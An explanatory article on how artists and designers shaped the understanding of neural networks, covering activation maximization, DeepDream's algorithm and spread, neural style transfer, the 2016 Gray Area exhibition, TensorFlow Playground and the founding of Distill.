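# How artists and designers have shaped the understanding of neural networks

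## What it means to look inside a neural network

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Such networks sort photographs, translate text and generate images, but the people who build them often cannot explain how a network arrives at a particular answer. Interpretability is the study of what a trained network computes and how. Much of this research is visual, and since 2015 artists, graphic designers and researchers with a strong sense of design have made many of the pictures, interactive web pages and exhibitions that help specialists and the public imagine the inside of a network.

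That work raises two questions. Did making and studying pictures lead to findings that held up when tested? And did the pictures and the words around them lead people to imagine human-like minds inside the software? Answering either question requires some idea of what there is inside a neural network to picture.

### From pixels to a label

Many of the best-known pictures came from GoogLeNet, which Szegedy, Liu and colleagues introduced in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014). GoogLeNet is an image classifier, a network that assigns a label to a picture. It takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and scores it against 1,000 categories, some as similar as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. The network receives each image as a list of 150,528 numbers, which are the red, green and blue values of every pixel.

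GoogLeNet passes these numbers through 22 layers of arithmetic. A neuron in the first layer covers a patch of 7 by 7 pixels. It multiplies each of the 147 numbers in the patch by a weight, adds up the products, adds one more learned number (the bias) and replaces a negative result with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, which is large when the patch resembles the pattern in the weights. The network repeats this calculation with the same weights at 112 by 112 positions across the image, and the repeated neuron is called a channel. The first layer has 64 channels, so it turns one photograph into about 800,000 activations.

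The next layer does the same kind of arithmetic on those activations, and so on through the network. Every so often the network also shrinks the grid of positions. Near the end, GoogLeNet has 1,024 channels on a 7-by-7 grid. It averages each channel to a single number, then converts the resulting 1,024 numbers into 1,000 scores. A last function, softmax, rescales the scores to sum to one, and the network chooses the label with the highest score. In *CNN Explainer*, a paper on an interactive teaching tool, Wang, Turko and colleagues (2020) write that early layers typically respond to simple features such as edges, and later ones to more complex features such as car headlights.

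During training, the program repeatedly compares its scores with the correct labels and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, so no engineer sets the weights.

### Why nobody can simply read the weights

Anyone with a neural network's file can print its weights. Szegedy and colleagues' layer-by-layer counts for GoogLeNet add up to about 6.8 million weights, which was modest even in 2014, since the network that won the ImageNet competition two years earlier had twelve times as many.

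Researchers can interpret the weights in a network's first layer by looking at them. Each weight multiplies the colour of a pixel, so a neuron's weights can be displayed as a tiny image, which often looks like an edge or a stroke. Weights in later layers are harder to interpret because they multiply the activations of channels in the layer before, and knowing that a connection has strength 0.03 doesn't help someone who doesn't yet know what either end responds to. Neurons also replace negative sums with zero, so a connection that matters for one photograph may do nothing for the next. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the field, attributes the difficulty of interpreting networks to this combination of millions of parameters and many nonlinear steps. The survey also found no agreed definition of "interpretability", which makes it hard to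 say when anyone has achieved it.

In the 1950s, the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat various images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light in certain positions and orientations. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, present the same strategy for artificial networks, in which researchers leave the weights unchanged and look for what makes a unit respond. One way is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep those that activate the unit most. These photographs, known as natural exemplars, can be ambiguous, because a unit that responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch could be responding to the bird or the branch.

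### Building an image that a neuron responds to

In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues argued that researchers need not search only through existing pictures to find what a unit responds to, because a computer can construct such an input. They called this technique activation maximization, and it is behind much of the imagery that followed.

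Activation maximization depends on the gradient. For an image and a chosen activation, the gradient is a list with one entry per input number, and each entry is the rate at which the activation changes as that number increases. If raising one pixel's red value by 0.01 raises the activation by 0.03, the gradient entry for that red value is about 3. A computer can calculate all 150,528 entries for a 224-by-224-pixel color image in one backward pass through the network. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the weights, while activation maximization keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image.

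In its common form, the goal is:

x* = argmax over x of [ a(x) − λR(x) ]

The symbol x stands for an image, and a(x) is the activation it produces in the part of the network under study. R(x) is a penalty that is high for images with some unwanted property, such as extreme pixel values or abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels. The researcher chooses λ (lambda), which sets how heavily the penalty counts. "Argmax over x" means the x that makes the whole expression as large as possible, and x* is that image. To search for x*, the program starts from random pixels, computes the gradient, and changes every pixel a little in the direction that raises the expression. It repeats this until the activation is high enough or it reaches a set number of steps.

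Erhan and colleagues held the overall magnitude of the image fixed instead of using R(x), so that the program could not raise the activation just by making every value larger. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman used the version with λ in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), with the sum of the squared pixel values as the penalty. They reported being the first to apply the method to classifiers trained on ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs also used to train GoogLeNet. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still uses the same gradient step.

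A researcher can choose a(x) to be one neuron, a whole channel, or the score for a class such as "bell pepper". Pictures made for any of these are called feature visualizations. DeepDream, the 2015 Google technique, boosts an entire layer at once.

The 2009 experiments gave some reason to trust such a picture. Erhan and colleagues used small networks trained on handwritten digits and on patches of natural images, and ran the procedure from nine random starts. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern. When they fed each finished pattern back into the network, it activated mainly the unit it came from and the others comparatively little.

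Larger classifiers were harder to visualize. Nguyen and colleagues report that without a penalty, the result is often fine-grained noise that people can't recognize, even though the network labels it "bell pepper" and the unit responds strongly. Researchers therefore add constraints, known as regularization, to make the image more recognizable. The image then reflects both the network and the constraints they chose. Offert (2017), working in a media arts programme in Santa Barbara, argues in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* that regularization is already an interpretation, so visualization both helps and hinders an intuitive understanding of the model.

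The input that activates a neuron most strongly may also be a poor guide to what it usually responds to. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) describe an example from the researcher Ferenc Huszár, in which a neuron responds to images of random static. The mathematically "optimal" input for that neuron could be a plain grey square, which looks nothing like static.

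### Generators, latent spaces and sparse autoencoders

A classifier turns an image into a label, while a generator produces something new, such as an image or a passage of text. The image generator that Nguyen and colleagues describe turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a picture. Its latent space is the space of all such codes. Each point corresponds to one possible picture, and moving between points changes the picture. Artists who work with generators spend much of their time choosing points and paths in latent space. Researchers can also run activation maximization there, adjusting the code instead of the pixels, which limits the search to images that the generator can make.

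Sparse autoencoders were developed because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes a GoogLeNet unit that responded to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and no single label fits it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts the activations of one layer of the first into a longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero for any given input. It then tries to rebuild the original activations from that list. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalizes using many non-zero entries at once. Researchers hope that each entry, called a feature, will stand for one nameable thing.

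In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a review of 138 studies of sparse autoencoders in language models, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat a feature's label as a hypothesis. They consider the evidence for a label weak if it consists only of a few selected examples. For stronger evidence, the label must predict when the feature will be active on new inputs, including inputs chosen to make the prediction fail.

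### Who counts as an artist or designer

For the history of these pictures, it makes sense to define artists as people who make work for exhibition, and designers as people who shape how a page, diagram or interface presents a network to readers. Job titles are a poor guide to this distinction, and several of the central figures do not fit one profession.

Alexander Mordvintsev, who developed DeepDream, joined Google as a software engineer and moved to its research unit after DeepDream's success, according to an ITMO News interview, *From ITMO to Google*. The label for one of Mordvintsev's works in a 2019 exhibition at the Barbican in London, reproduced by Google Arts & Culture, reads "scientist, artist and Google engineer". Mike Tyka, who co-wrote the first DeepDream post, had been making sculpture since 2009. Tyka has a doctorate in biophysics, has helped map fly and mouse brains, and now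 does climate research at Google. Tom White exhibits internationally as an artist and is a senior lecturer in media design at Victoria University of Wellington, with a mathematics degree and a master's from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to the university's *Tom White* page. *Feature Visualization* acknowledges Shan Carter for feedback on the article's design. Eight years later, Carter co-wrote *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a research paper on the inner workings of a language model.

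Careers like these often make it unclear whether "artists" or "scientists" deserve credit for a picture. It is easier to establish what the picture led to.

### Testing a picture

A visual work yields a scientific insight if it produces a falsifiable claim, and testing either supports that claim or leads to a better one. This standard follows Leavitt and Morcos, who argued that interpretability researchers relied too heavily on intuition. They warned that an evocative graphic "can elicit a strong feeling of comprehension" whether or not it depicts the network faithfully. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) call for interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and judge that many still fall short.

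*Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), the blog post behind DeepDream, shows generated images of what one classifier associated with dumbbells. The dumbbells had muscular arms attached, and the post suggests that the network may never have been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. That claim could be false, and it would be easy to check by looking through the training photographs or testing the classifier on dumbbells lying on the floor. The post reports neither check, so by this standard its explanation is a good hypothesis but not yet an insight.

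In a second case, one image for GoogLeNet's unit 143 suggested to Olah and colleagues that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. They then generated several images under a rule that forced them to differ, and some of these had no eyes and curved the other way. They revised their reading to fur texture. Real photographs broadly supported this, including one of a spoon with a similar colour and texture. The first claim failed and a better one replaced it, which is enough to pass, but only modestly, because the people who made the pictures also judged the match by eye and did not test what the unit contributes to the network's answers. Leavitt and Morcos would ask for a claim about function, for instance that disabling curve-detecting neurons lowers accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective those neurons are.

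A work misleads if people draw false conclusions from it. One such conclusion is anthropomorphism, the attribution of human perception, intention or experience to something that may have none. Judging whether a work misleads requires evidence about its viewers as well as the network, because people may see through a flawed picture or misunderstand an accurate one. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision, show why both kinds of evidence matter. Leavitt and Morcos recount an experiment in which Julius Adebayo and colleagues reset a model's weights to random values, and many of the mapping methods still produced nearly the same map. Anyone who took such a map as an explanation of what the model had learned was mistaken. In a separate study, people who saw saliency maps became no better at predicting a network's answers. This result shows that the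 maps didn't help those people, but it doesn't show that the maps misled them.

Supplying a tool and attracting public attention are two other kinds of contribution. Olah and colleagues published the code for their images as an open-source library, Lucid, which can be useful to other researchers even if unit 143 was misinterpreted. The Barbican exhibition ran for more than three months. Attendance at such a show can measure public interest in neural networks, but not whether visitors left with a correct understanding of them.

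## DeepDream and its move from research blog to gallery, 2015–2016

Within a few weeks in the summer of 2015, DeepDream gave artists a new tool and brought neural networks to a large audience. It began as an attempt to add detail to photographs.

Alexander Mordvintsev was then working at Google in Zurich on SafeSearch, which keeps spam and pornography out of search results, and studying image classifiers as a side project. One night in May, Mordvintsev woke from a nightmare and at two in the morning tried an experiment that had been planned for some time, according to an interview in Bailey's *DeepDream Creator Unveils Very First Images After Three Years* (2019). The aim was to sharpen a photograph by having a network fill in missing detail, a task known as super-resolution. But the network was a classifier, and amplifying the faint traces of familiar patterns it detected produced detail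 that had little to do with the photograph.

Accounts of that night differ. An article by the journalist Steven Levy, excerpted in Afflictor's *An Intruder Had Crossed The Threshold*, also mentions a nightmare and dates it to 18 May. In *DeepDream*, the historian of science Arthur I. Miller gives the same date, but writes that Mordvintsev got up to check for an intruder and had finished a report on the results by two o'clock. One of the early pictures that Bailey published is dated 16 May, so there may have been earlier attempts.

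According to Miller, Mordvintsev made the first picture from a photograph of a cat and a beagle, using only the part with the cat. The result was a creature with extra eyes on its head and haunches and doglike features all over its body. Researchers at Oxford had already been reconstructing photographs from the activations in a single layer to see how much of the original that layer preserved. Mordvintsev instead changed the photograph to make those activations stronger. The pictures went up on an internal Google site in the middle of the night in Zurich, late afternoon at the California headquarters, and quickly spread among the staff.

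### Pictures as a check on learning

In June, Mordvintsev, Christopher Olah and Mike Tyka presented the work on Google's research blog. They called it "Inceptionism", after the Inception design on which GoogLeNet is based, and proposed using it to check what a classifier has learned. For example, engineers who train a classifier on pictures of forks hope it learns that a fork has a handle and a few tines, and that colour and size don't matter. They could check this by generating a picture that raises the classifier's score for "fork".

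They made some of their pictures this way. For others, which became known as DeepDream, they started from a photograph or painting and amplified a whole layer. Layers near the input produced strokes and simple ornament. Later layers produced animals and buildings, and the starting picture influenced which ones. Towers and pagodas appeared along horizons, and birds and insects appeared among leaves. In the post, they claimed only that these pictures gave a "qualitative sense" of how abstract a layer's patterns are.

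### How the algorithm works

Google's *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, a notebook of explanations and runnable code, contains the full procedure. The user picks a layer, and the program adjusts the image x to increase

J(x) = ½ Σ aᵢ(x)²

where the sum runs over every activation aᵢ in that layer. The notebook's default is a layer about halfway through GoogLeNet. The weights stay fixed, as in all activation maximization. With the default settings, the program works as follows:

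1. It makes three smaller copies of the picture, each 1.4 times smaller than the one before. The sample photograph of a sky is 1,024 pixels wide, so the copies are about 731, 522 and 373 pixels wide.
2. Starting with the smallest copy, it shifts the picture by a random amount, up to 32 pixels in each direction. Whatever leaves one edge comes back in at the opposite edge.
3. It runs the picture through the network as far as the chosen layer, computes the gradient of J for every pixel value, changes the pixels in that direction and undoes the shift.
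4. It repeats the shift and the change ten times.
5. It subtracts the copy it started from, which leaves only the added detail. It enlarges this detail, adds it to the next larger copy and starts again from the shift.

The full run takes 40 steps. Working at several sizes matters because a neuron in the chosen layer covers a patch with a fixed number of pixels. That patch may cover a whole cloud on the smallest copy but only a wisp of it on the largest, so the program draws large creatures first and then smaller ones inside them. The notebook lists the random shift only as a trick for getting good images. It probably helps because the network samples the picture on a grid. Without the shift, the program can raise J with patterns that work only when they line up exactly with that grid.

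DeepDream amplifies what a layer already detects because its objective squares the activations. The rate at which ½a² changes with a is a, so the program changes each activation in proportion to its current size. Suppose a layer has only two detectors, with activations of 3 and 1, and the program can adjust each without affecting the other. The objective is ½(a₁² + a₂²). With a step of 0.1, the first activation grows by 0.3 and the second by 0.1, so both grow by 10%, as they do at every later step.

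| Step | Activation 1 | Activation 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 7.8 | 2.6 | 5.2 |

If the program maximized the plain sum a₁ + a₂ instead, both activations would grow by 0.1 per step. After ten steps they would be 4 and 2, with the gap unchanged. Under the squared objective, the program does not directly raise an activation that is at zero, so a detector at zero becomes active only if changes made for other detectors happen to activate it.

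The example leaves out that real detectors share pixels. A patch that the program turns into a dog's face has less room for a bird, so a small initial lead can decide which one appears. The example also leaves out that the released code rescales every step so that pixel values change by 1.5 on average, on a scale from 0 to 255. With the same kind of rescaling, the two activations in the example would grow by constant amounts instead of compounding, and would reach 4.5 and 1.5 after ten steps, still a ratio of three to one.

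To make the endlessly zooming videos, the program enlarges each finished picture by about 5% and uses it as the next starting picture. The notebook repeats this 100 times. By then the frame covers an area that was about six pixels wide in the original photograph, so almost everything in it comes from the program. Random noise works equally well as a starting point. Google's engineers noticed that some patterns kept returning and compared them to basins of attraction, states that a process settles into from many different starting points.

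### Why there are so many dogs

Many DeepDream pictures are full of dogs because of the training data. ImageNet's annual competition used 1,000 categories, of which 120 were dog breeds, according to Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), though Miller counts 118. The organizers had replaced 90 other categories with dog breeds in 2012 to test whether classifiers could make fine distinctions. Each category had between 732 and 1,300 training photographs, so dogs made up between 7% and 12% of the 1.28 million pictures.

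A network that must tell a Siberian husky from an Eskimo dog needs to detect small differences in fur, ears and muzzles, which may explain how that share was enough to fill the images with dogs. Mordvintsev told Bailey that the number of breeds creates a strong bias. Mordvintsev and colleagues also described the network behind their animal pictures as one trained mostly on animals. Rhizome (2015), a digital art organization, used a Reddit thread about the competition to explain why there were so many eyes and dog faces. It added that one competing team had looked for dogs' heads because their bodies change shape too much. However, that team had designed its head detector by hand, so its choice is little evidence of what GoogLeNet learned.

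Better evidence comes from networks trained on other pictures. The Google team ran the same procedure on a version of GoogLeNet trained on Places, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) collection of scene photographs, and got buildings and landscapes. The German artist Mario Klingemann trained a network on album covers, with "skull" as one of the categories, and found that it tended to turn faces into skulls. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the dog breeds, which would require training the same network with and without them, but both fit the explanation's prediction that different training pictures will produce different imagery.

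The choice of layer also affects which shapes appear. The artist Gene Kogan, whose *Deepdream prototypes* (2015) collects early experiments, found shapes like chalices by amplifying an earlier layer of the network. So the dogs reflect both the training data and the layer that most people used. The pictures led many people to ask what was in ImageNet, although the number of dog breeds in it was already public.

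### The dumbbells with arms

The blog post's explanation that the dumbbells had arms because of the training photographs was only a guess, but some readers took it as fact. Popular Science's *These Are What the Google Artificial Intelligence's Dreams Look Like* stated that the arms appeared because they were common in pictures of dumbbells. It added that the work had helped Google refine its image processing, though the blog post reports no such refinement. A commentator in The Conversation went further and took the picture as evidence that the network cannot separate what is essential to a concept from what often accompanies it.

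*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) had already described a suitable test, called occlusion, in which researchers cover part of a picture and measure how the network's output changes. The experiments showed that the classifier was highly sensitive to local structure and did not rely only on the broad scene. With dumbbells, one could cover the arm and see whether the score for "dumbbell" falls, then cover the dumbbell and see whether the arm alone keeps the score high.

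In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues later carried out this kind of investigation across all of ImageNet, looking for objects that often accompany a class and can trigger its label on their own. For each class, they broke a classifier's score into components that capture differences among the training photographs, then used activation maximization to generate a picture for each component, starting from plain grey. They needed a classifier trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to its input, because an ordinary one would have produced meaningless noise. A person then compared the generated pictures with the training photographs that scored highest on the same component.

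One picture generated for "hummingbird" showed a bird feeder and no bird. Neuhaus and colleagues checked the training photographs labelled "hummingbird" and found a feeder visible in 15% of them and part of one in another 15%. They collected real photographs of feeders without hummingbirds. Four classifiers, three of which were not used to generate the picture, labelled these photographs "hummingbird", even when there were bees on the feeder and "bee" was an available label. The researchers selected photographs that fooled the classifiers, so these examples show that the error occurs but not how often. They found 322 such misleading features in 233 classes.

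"Dumbbell" is among the 100 classes in their test set, so classifiers do label some pictures "dumbbell" that contain no dumbbell. This supports the general suspicion in the 2015 post, but doesn't by itself show that arms are the cause. *SpurLens* (2025) tested five newer models that handle both images and text, using possible cues suggested by GPT-4. The strongest cue for dumbbells was a yoga block for two of the models, and a kettlebell, a fitness tracker and floor tiles for the other three. Arms were not the strongest cue for any of them. Google used a different model in 2015, so this result can't refute the original guess.

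The dumbbell picture therefore still only illustrates a possible error. The hummingbird feeder case also began with this kind of picture, but it became a finding because researchers then counted training photographs and tested the classifiers on real photographs.

### The code reaches artists

Google released its code on 1 July 2015 under the name DeepDream. In the announcement, *DeepDream*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) explained that programmers and artists had been asking how to make the pictures, and invited people to choose their own images, layers and zoom settings and share the results with the tag #deepdream. The original post had 2,324 comments when KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported on it. The name and the language of machine dreams stuck, and DeepDream soon had critics, including the artist Hito Steyerl.

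Using the code took some skill. Klingemann told Bailey that installing Caffe, the software it ran on, was "a very painful hurdle". Websites soon made installation unnecessary, and Popular Science's *Now You Can Turn Your Photos Into Computerized Nightmares With 'Deep Dream'* pointed readers to two services that needed only an uploaded photograph. Bailey, who had used an app to transform a portrait, thinks this ease of use made the style kitsch within a month or so. Mordvintsev disagreed, because people had written to say that DeepDream drew them into machine learning, some of them to begin doctorates, and because the same network could still produce new patterns for anyone more selective about what to amplify. Researchers later refined the method in that direction.

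In *Exploring the Intersection of Art and Machine Intelligence*, Tyka (2016) names Amanda Peterson, Memo Akten, Samim Winiger, Kyle McDonald and Kogan among the artists who took up the code immediately. Several of them altered the procedure. Kogan made animations by zooming repeatedly while switching between layers. Klingemann, tired of what people called "puppyslugs", switched off selected activations for the textures this produced, and named the technique "neural lobotomy". Researchers also disable parts of a network, but they do it to measure what those parts contribute to its answers.

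### Style transfer

In August 2015, three researchers in Tübingen, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), published a second technique that artists adopted just as fast. *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* showed how to combine the content of one picture with the style of another. Its best-known examples show a photograph of the Tübingen riverfront in the styles of Turner, van Gogh, Munch, Picasso and Kandinsky. As in DeepDream, the program keeps a classifier's weights fixed and uses gradients to change an image. The aim, however, is to match activations from the photograph and correlations between activations from the painting, rather than to make activations as large as possible.

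The program measures the difference in content by comparing the new image with the photograph in one of the network's later layers. It subtracts one image's activations from the other's for every channel and position, squares the differences and adds them up. Gatys and colleagues chose a later layer after reconstructing pictures from each layer in turn. Early layers reproduced the original almost perfectly, while later ones kept the objects and their arrangement but lost the exact pixels. Using a later layer therefore lets the program change colours and brushwork.

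For style, the program ignores where things are and records which channels tend to be active together. For channels i and j in one layer it computes

Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ FᵢₖFⱼₖ

where Fᵢₖ is the activation of channel i at position k. Suppose one channel has activations 2, 0, 1 and 0 at four positions, and another has 1, 0, 3 and 0. The sum of the products is 2 + 0 + 3 + 0 = 5. Shuffling the four positions, in the same way for both channels, still gives 5. A painting in which blue and swirling strokes occur together will thus have a high value for that pair of channels, wherever on the canvas the strokes are. The program calculates such values for every pair of channels in five layers, from fine texture to larger structures, and penalizes differences between the new image and the painting.

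It then starts from random noise and changes the pixels to reduce

L = αL_content + βL_style

The weights α and β set the balance between the photograph and the painting's style. Gatys and colleagues made β 1,000 or 10,000 times larger than α in their examples based on famous paintings. A still larger β produces texture in which the photograph is hard to make out, while a smaller one keeps the photograph clear but loses much of the style.

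Gatys and colleagues reported as their key finding that the network's representations of content and style are separable, though they acknowledged that the separation is incomplete because usually no image matches both sources perfectly. Their evidence is the pictures, which show that one can vary local texture while keeping the layout of a scene recognizable. "Style" here means only the colours and local patterns that the calculation captures, not Munch's choice of subject or the composition of a Turner.

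Tyka says programmers soon rewrote both techniques for other software and built Twitter bots around style transfer. By the following summer, according to Scientific American's *Neural Networks for Artists*, Kogan was showing audiences a video shot from a New York subway train window and redrawn in the style of *The Starry Night*.

### The Gray Area exhibition

On 26 February 2016, Google and the Gray Area Foundation for the Arts, a San Francisco nonprofit, opened an exhibition of 29 works made with neural networks and auctioned them to benefit the foundation. The curator, Joshua To, led virtual reality design at Google. Most people had seen DeepDream only on phones and laptops, and To wanted them to see it in large, framed prints. Gray Area's *DeepDream* (2016) lists eleven artists, several of them Google employees, including Mordvintsev and Tyka.

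To also wanted visitors to leave with "a solid understanding" of neural networks, according to Gray Area's account. The organizers wrote a brochure that explained four techniques in plain language: DeepDream, a fractal version of it, class visualization and style transfer. Each technique had a symbol, which also appeared on the labels beside the works so that visitors could look it up in the brochure. The label for Klingemann's sepia tangle of eyes and jawlines had a set of concentric rings, the symbol for DeepDream.

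The symbols were useful because some works no longer directly showed what a network had learned. For *Cellism*, Tyka combined three of the techniques, according to Google Arts & Culture's *Cellism*. Class visualization supplied a cello, DeepDream added further patterns, and style transfer brought in material from another picture. Tyka used style transfer across this series of instruments to adjust colour and texture. Much of the print's surface therefore does not show what GoogLeNet had learned about cellos.

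Akten's print, almost two metres wide, sold for $8,000, the highest price of the night, and the event raised about $97,600 in total. Akten had used DeepDream to cover a satellite photograph of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, with eye-like forms. *All watched over by machines of loving grace* (2015), on Akten's website memo.tv, connects the picture to mass surveillance and argues that internet companies and governments pay for much of the progress in machine learning because they want to interpret the data they collect. The eyes support a point about who builds such networks and why, which does not depend on how GoogLeNet works. Some news coverage was less careful than the brochure. Brueck (2016), writing in *Fortune*, called Google's software "painters" before explaining that researchers and artists had fed it the images.

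A free symposium the next day brought artists and machine learning researchers together for talks and workshops. Google's Doug Eck said at the symposium that the field was giving artists "genuinely new tools", according to Gray Area's *DeepDream Art and Machine Learning Symposium 2016 recap*. Google also set up Artists and Machine Intelligence, a programme in which artists work with its engineers. Klingemann was already in a machine learning residency at the Google Cultural Institute in Paris, and universities in London and New York had begun teaching courses on machine learning and art.

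## Interactive explanations and the journal Distill, 2011–2021

While DeepDream pictures were spreading through apps and galleries, programmers and designers were building web pages where anyone could alter a small neural network and watch the effect. These pages drew on Bret Victor's older argument, in *Explorable Explanations* (2011), that readers should be able to test an author's claims inside the document.

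One of Victor's examples concerns a California ballot proposal to add $18 to car owners' annual registration bills to pay for state parks. Readers can drag the $18 up or down, and the park budget and visitor numbers in the next paragraph change at once. Another is a textbook passage on a digital audio filter. A printed book would give the equations and perhaps two sample graphs, but Victor's readers can try any setting and discover that one formula is only an approximation and that the filter becomes unstable at some settings.

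Victor thought most interactive widgets failed as explanations because they "dump the user in a sandbox". In an explorable explanation, the author still had to guide the reader and raise questions worth answering.

### Networks small enough to watch

*Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (Olah, 2014) animates networks with only two inputs, so every example is a point on a plane. In one animation, a network learns to separate two intertwined spirals of points. Each layer moves the points, and by the last layer a straight line can divide them.

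Olah also argues in the essay that layers of the kind he used, with as many neurons as inputs, stretch and squeeze the sheet but never cut or fold it. If one group of points forms a ring around the other, a network with two neurons per layer cannot separate them with a straight line, because it would have to cut the ring. A third neuron adds a dimension, so the network can lift the middle points out of the ring.

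The claim is correct, but it was less useful to Olah than hoped. About a decade later, Olah wrote on Hacker News, as colah, that topology, the study of properties that survive stretching, had helped little in understanding what goes on inside networks. Olah said it had worked better to look for concepts as directions among a network's activations, and for the connections between those concepts.

Andrej Karpathy, then at Stanford, wrote ConvNetJS, a library that trains neural networks in a web browser. Visitors to his demos could watch a network train without installing anything.

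### TensorFlow Playground

The best-known descendant of these experiments is TensorFlow Playground, which Daniel Smilkov and Shan Carter built at Google. It was online by 12 April 2016, when users of the forum MetaFilter were discussing it. *Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks* (Smilkov, Carter and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a tool for people who want to get a feel for neural networks without writing code.

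The user picks one of four artificial data sets, such as two clusters, a disc inside a ring, or two spirals. Each data point has a horizontal position, x₁, and a vertical position, x₂, and is either orange or blue. The network receives x₁ and x₂ and must predict the colour. Pressing "play" starts the training, and the picture changes as the weights change.

Every neuron appears as a small square containing a heatmap. To draw it, the program feeds the network positions from all over the sheet and colours each one by the neuron's activation, blue for positive and orange for negative. Take a neuron with weights of 1 and −1 and no bias, which passes its sum through tanh, a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Its activation is

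a = tanh(x₁ − x₂)

This is zero wherever x₁ equals x₂, so the heatmap has a pale diagonal with blue on the lower right and orange on the upper left. If a first-layer neuron receives only x₁ and x₂, its boundary is always straight. Neurons in later layers combine these maps, and their heatmaps can contain corners, curves and islands.

Lines between the squares represent weights. A thicker line means a weight further from zero, and the colour shows its sign, blue for positive and orange for negative. A thick blue line carries one neuron's pattern strongly into the next, and a thick orange line does the same with the pattern's colours swapped. A user can follow the arithmetic by eye, from the inputs on the left to the large heatmap of the network's prediction on the right.

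*Understanding neural networks with TensorFlow Playground* (Sato, 2016), a walk-through for beginners, shows how this works on data that no single line can divide. Three hidden neurons each draw one line, and the output neuron combines them into a roughly triangular region around one group. Readers can also easily check Olah's point about the ring in the Playground. A network with one hidden layer of tanh neurons needs at least three of them to close a boundary around the disc.

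The spiral is the hardest of the data sets. Any straight line crosses both arms several times, so a single neuron gets many of the points wrong however long it trains. Users who add neurons and layers may see the first layer draw lines, the next combine them into patches, and the last form a rough spiral. Sato's version takes a couple of minutes to train.

The user can make a problem easier by adding layers or by supplying functions of the inputs, such as x₁² and x₂². With these two squares as inputs, one neuron can separate a disc from a ring without a hidden layer, because the boundary x₁² + x₂² = r² is a straight line when the squares are the axes.

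Smilkov and colleagues also show a network that fails. It is trained at the highest learning rate, the setting for how far each weight moves per step, and after many passes through the data it has still completely failed, with thick lines and harsh, high-contrast heatmaps. In another network, several neurons in the first hidden layer nearly solve the problem, so much of the network after that layer is redundant. The researchers write that choosing such settings in real systems depends on intuition and experience as much as theory, and that gaining this experience normally means programming and training many networks.

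They designed the Playground's controls for teaching. The web address changes with every setting, so a teacher can prepare a network and send students the link. Teachers can also hide controls that a lesson doesn't need. Kahng, Thorat and colleagues report in *GAN Lab* (2018) that Google used the Playground in its machine learning course for employees.

It is less clear how much people learn from the Playground. Smilkov and colleagues saw onlookers laugh and gasp as a network struggled with the spirals, and found Reddit users competing to solve them and posting screenshots of their winning settings. This is good evidence that people enjoyed the tool, but the researchers did not test anyone's understanding before and after using it. One MetaFilter user, quoted in *Digital Neurons in your Browser* (2016), was baffled and asked for a "for dummies" article. By Victor's standard, the Playground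 alone is close to a sandbox, and Sato's walk-through supplied the guidance it lacked. Researchers ran a learning trial in 2026 on a later tool, Transformer Explainer.

### What two inputs leave out

A Playground heatmap is a nearly complete record of what a neuron does, because a grid of a few thousand points covers the whole two-dimensional range of inputs. Nobody can draw such a map for a neuron in GoogLeNet, which takes 150,528 numbers as input. Even if each number could be only high or low, the number of possible images would have more than 45,000 digits. Researchers can look at only a few of these images, which is how Olah and colleagues first mistook unit 143 for a detector of dogs' heads.

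*Visualizing Representations*, another of Olah's essays, also points out that people can see what a low-dimensional network is doing just by looking at it, but that most useful networks are not low-dimensional. In the 2014 essay, Olah had also warned that the spirals are difficult only because the networks are so narrow, and that wider ones would separate them easily. The drama that made onlookers gasp therefore came partly from using such small networks.

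The Playground also cannot show what large networks learn from photographs or text, because its data contain no fur, faces or grammar and its networks have no channels like GoogLeNet's. Kahng and colleagues, who built a similar tool for a type of image generator, noted in 2018 that most interactive tools still covered only simpler models. Their tool also used two-dimensional points instead of pictures.

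Sato moves quickly from the spirals to networks that recognize images and play Go. He compares the computer first to a junior worker and then to an experienced employee who picks out the essential signal from emails and phone calls. The spirals show that layers can build complicated boundaries from simple ones, but they don't support the comparison with an employee's judgement.

### The founding of Distill

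Carter, a former newspaper graphics editor, and Olah launched the journal Distill on 20 March 2017, after several months of informal publication. In their announcement on Google's research blog, Carter and Olah (2017) wrote that no research venue was dedicated to interactive explanations, so people who made them got little academic credit. OpenAI, DeepMind and the nonprofit laboratory YC Research were partners in the project. Early articles covered handwriting generation and t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data on a flat page. The journal later published much of the research that turned dream-like images into a method for studying networks.

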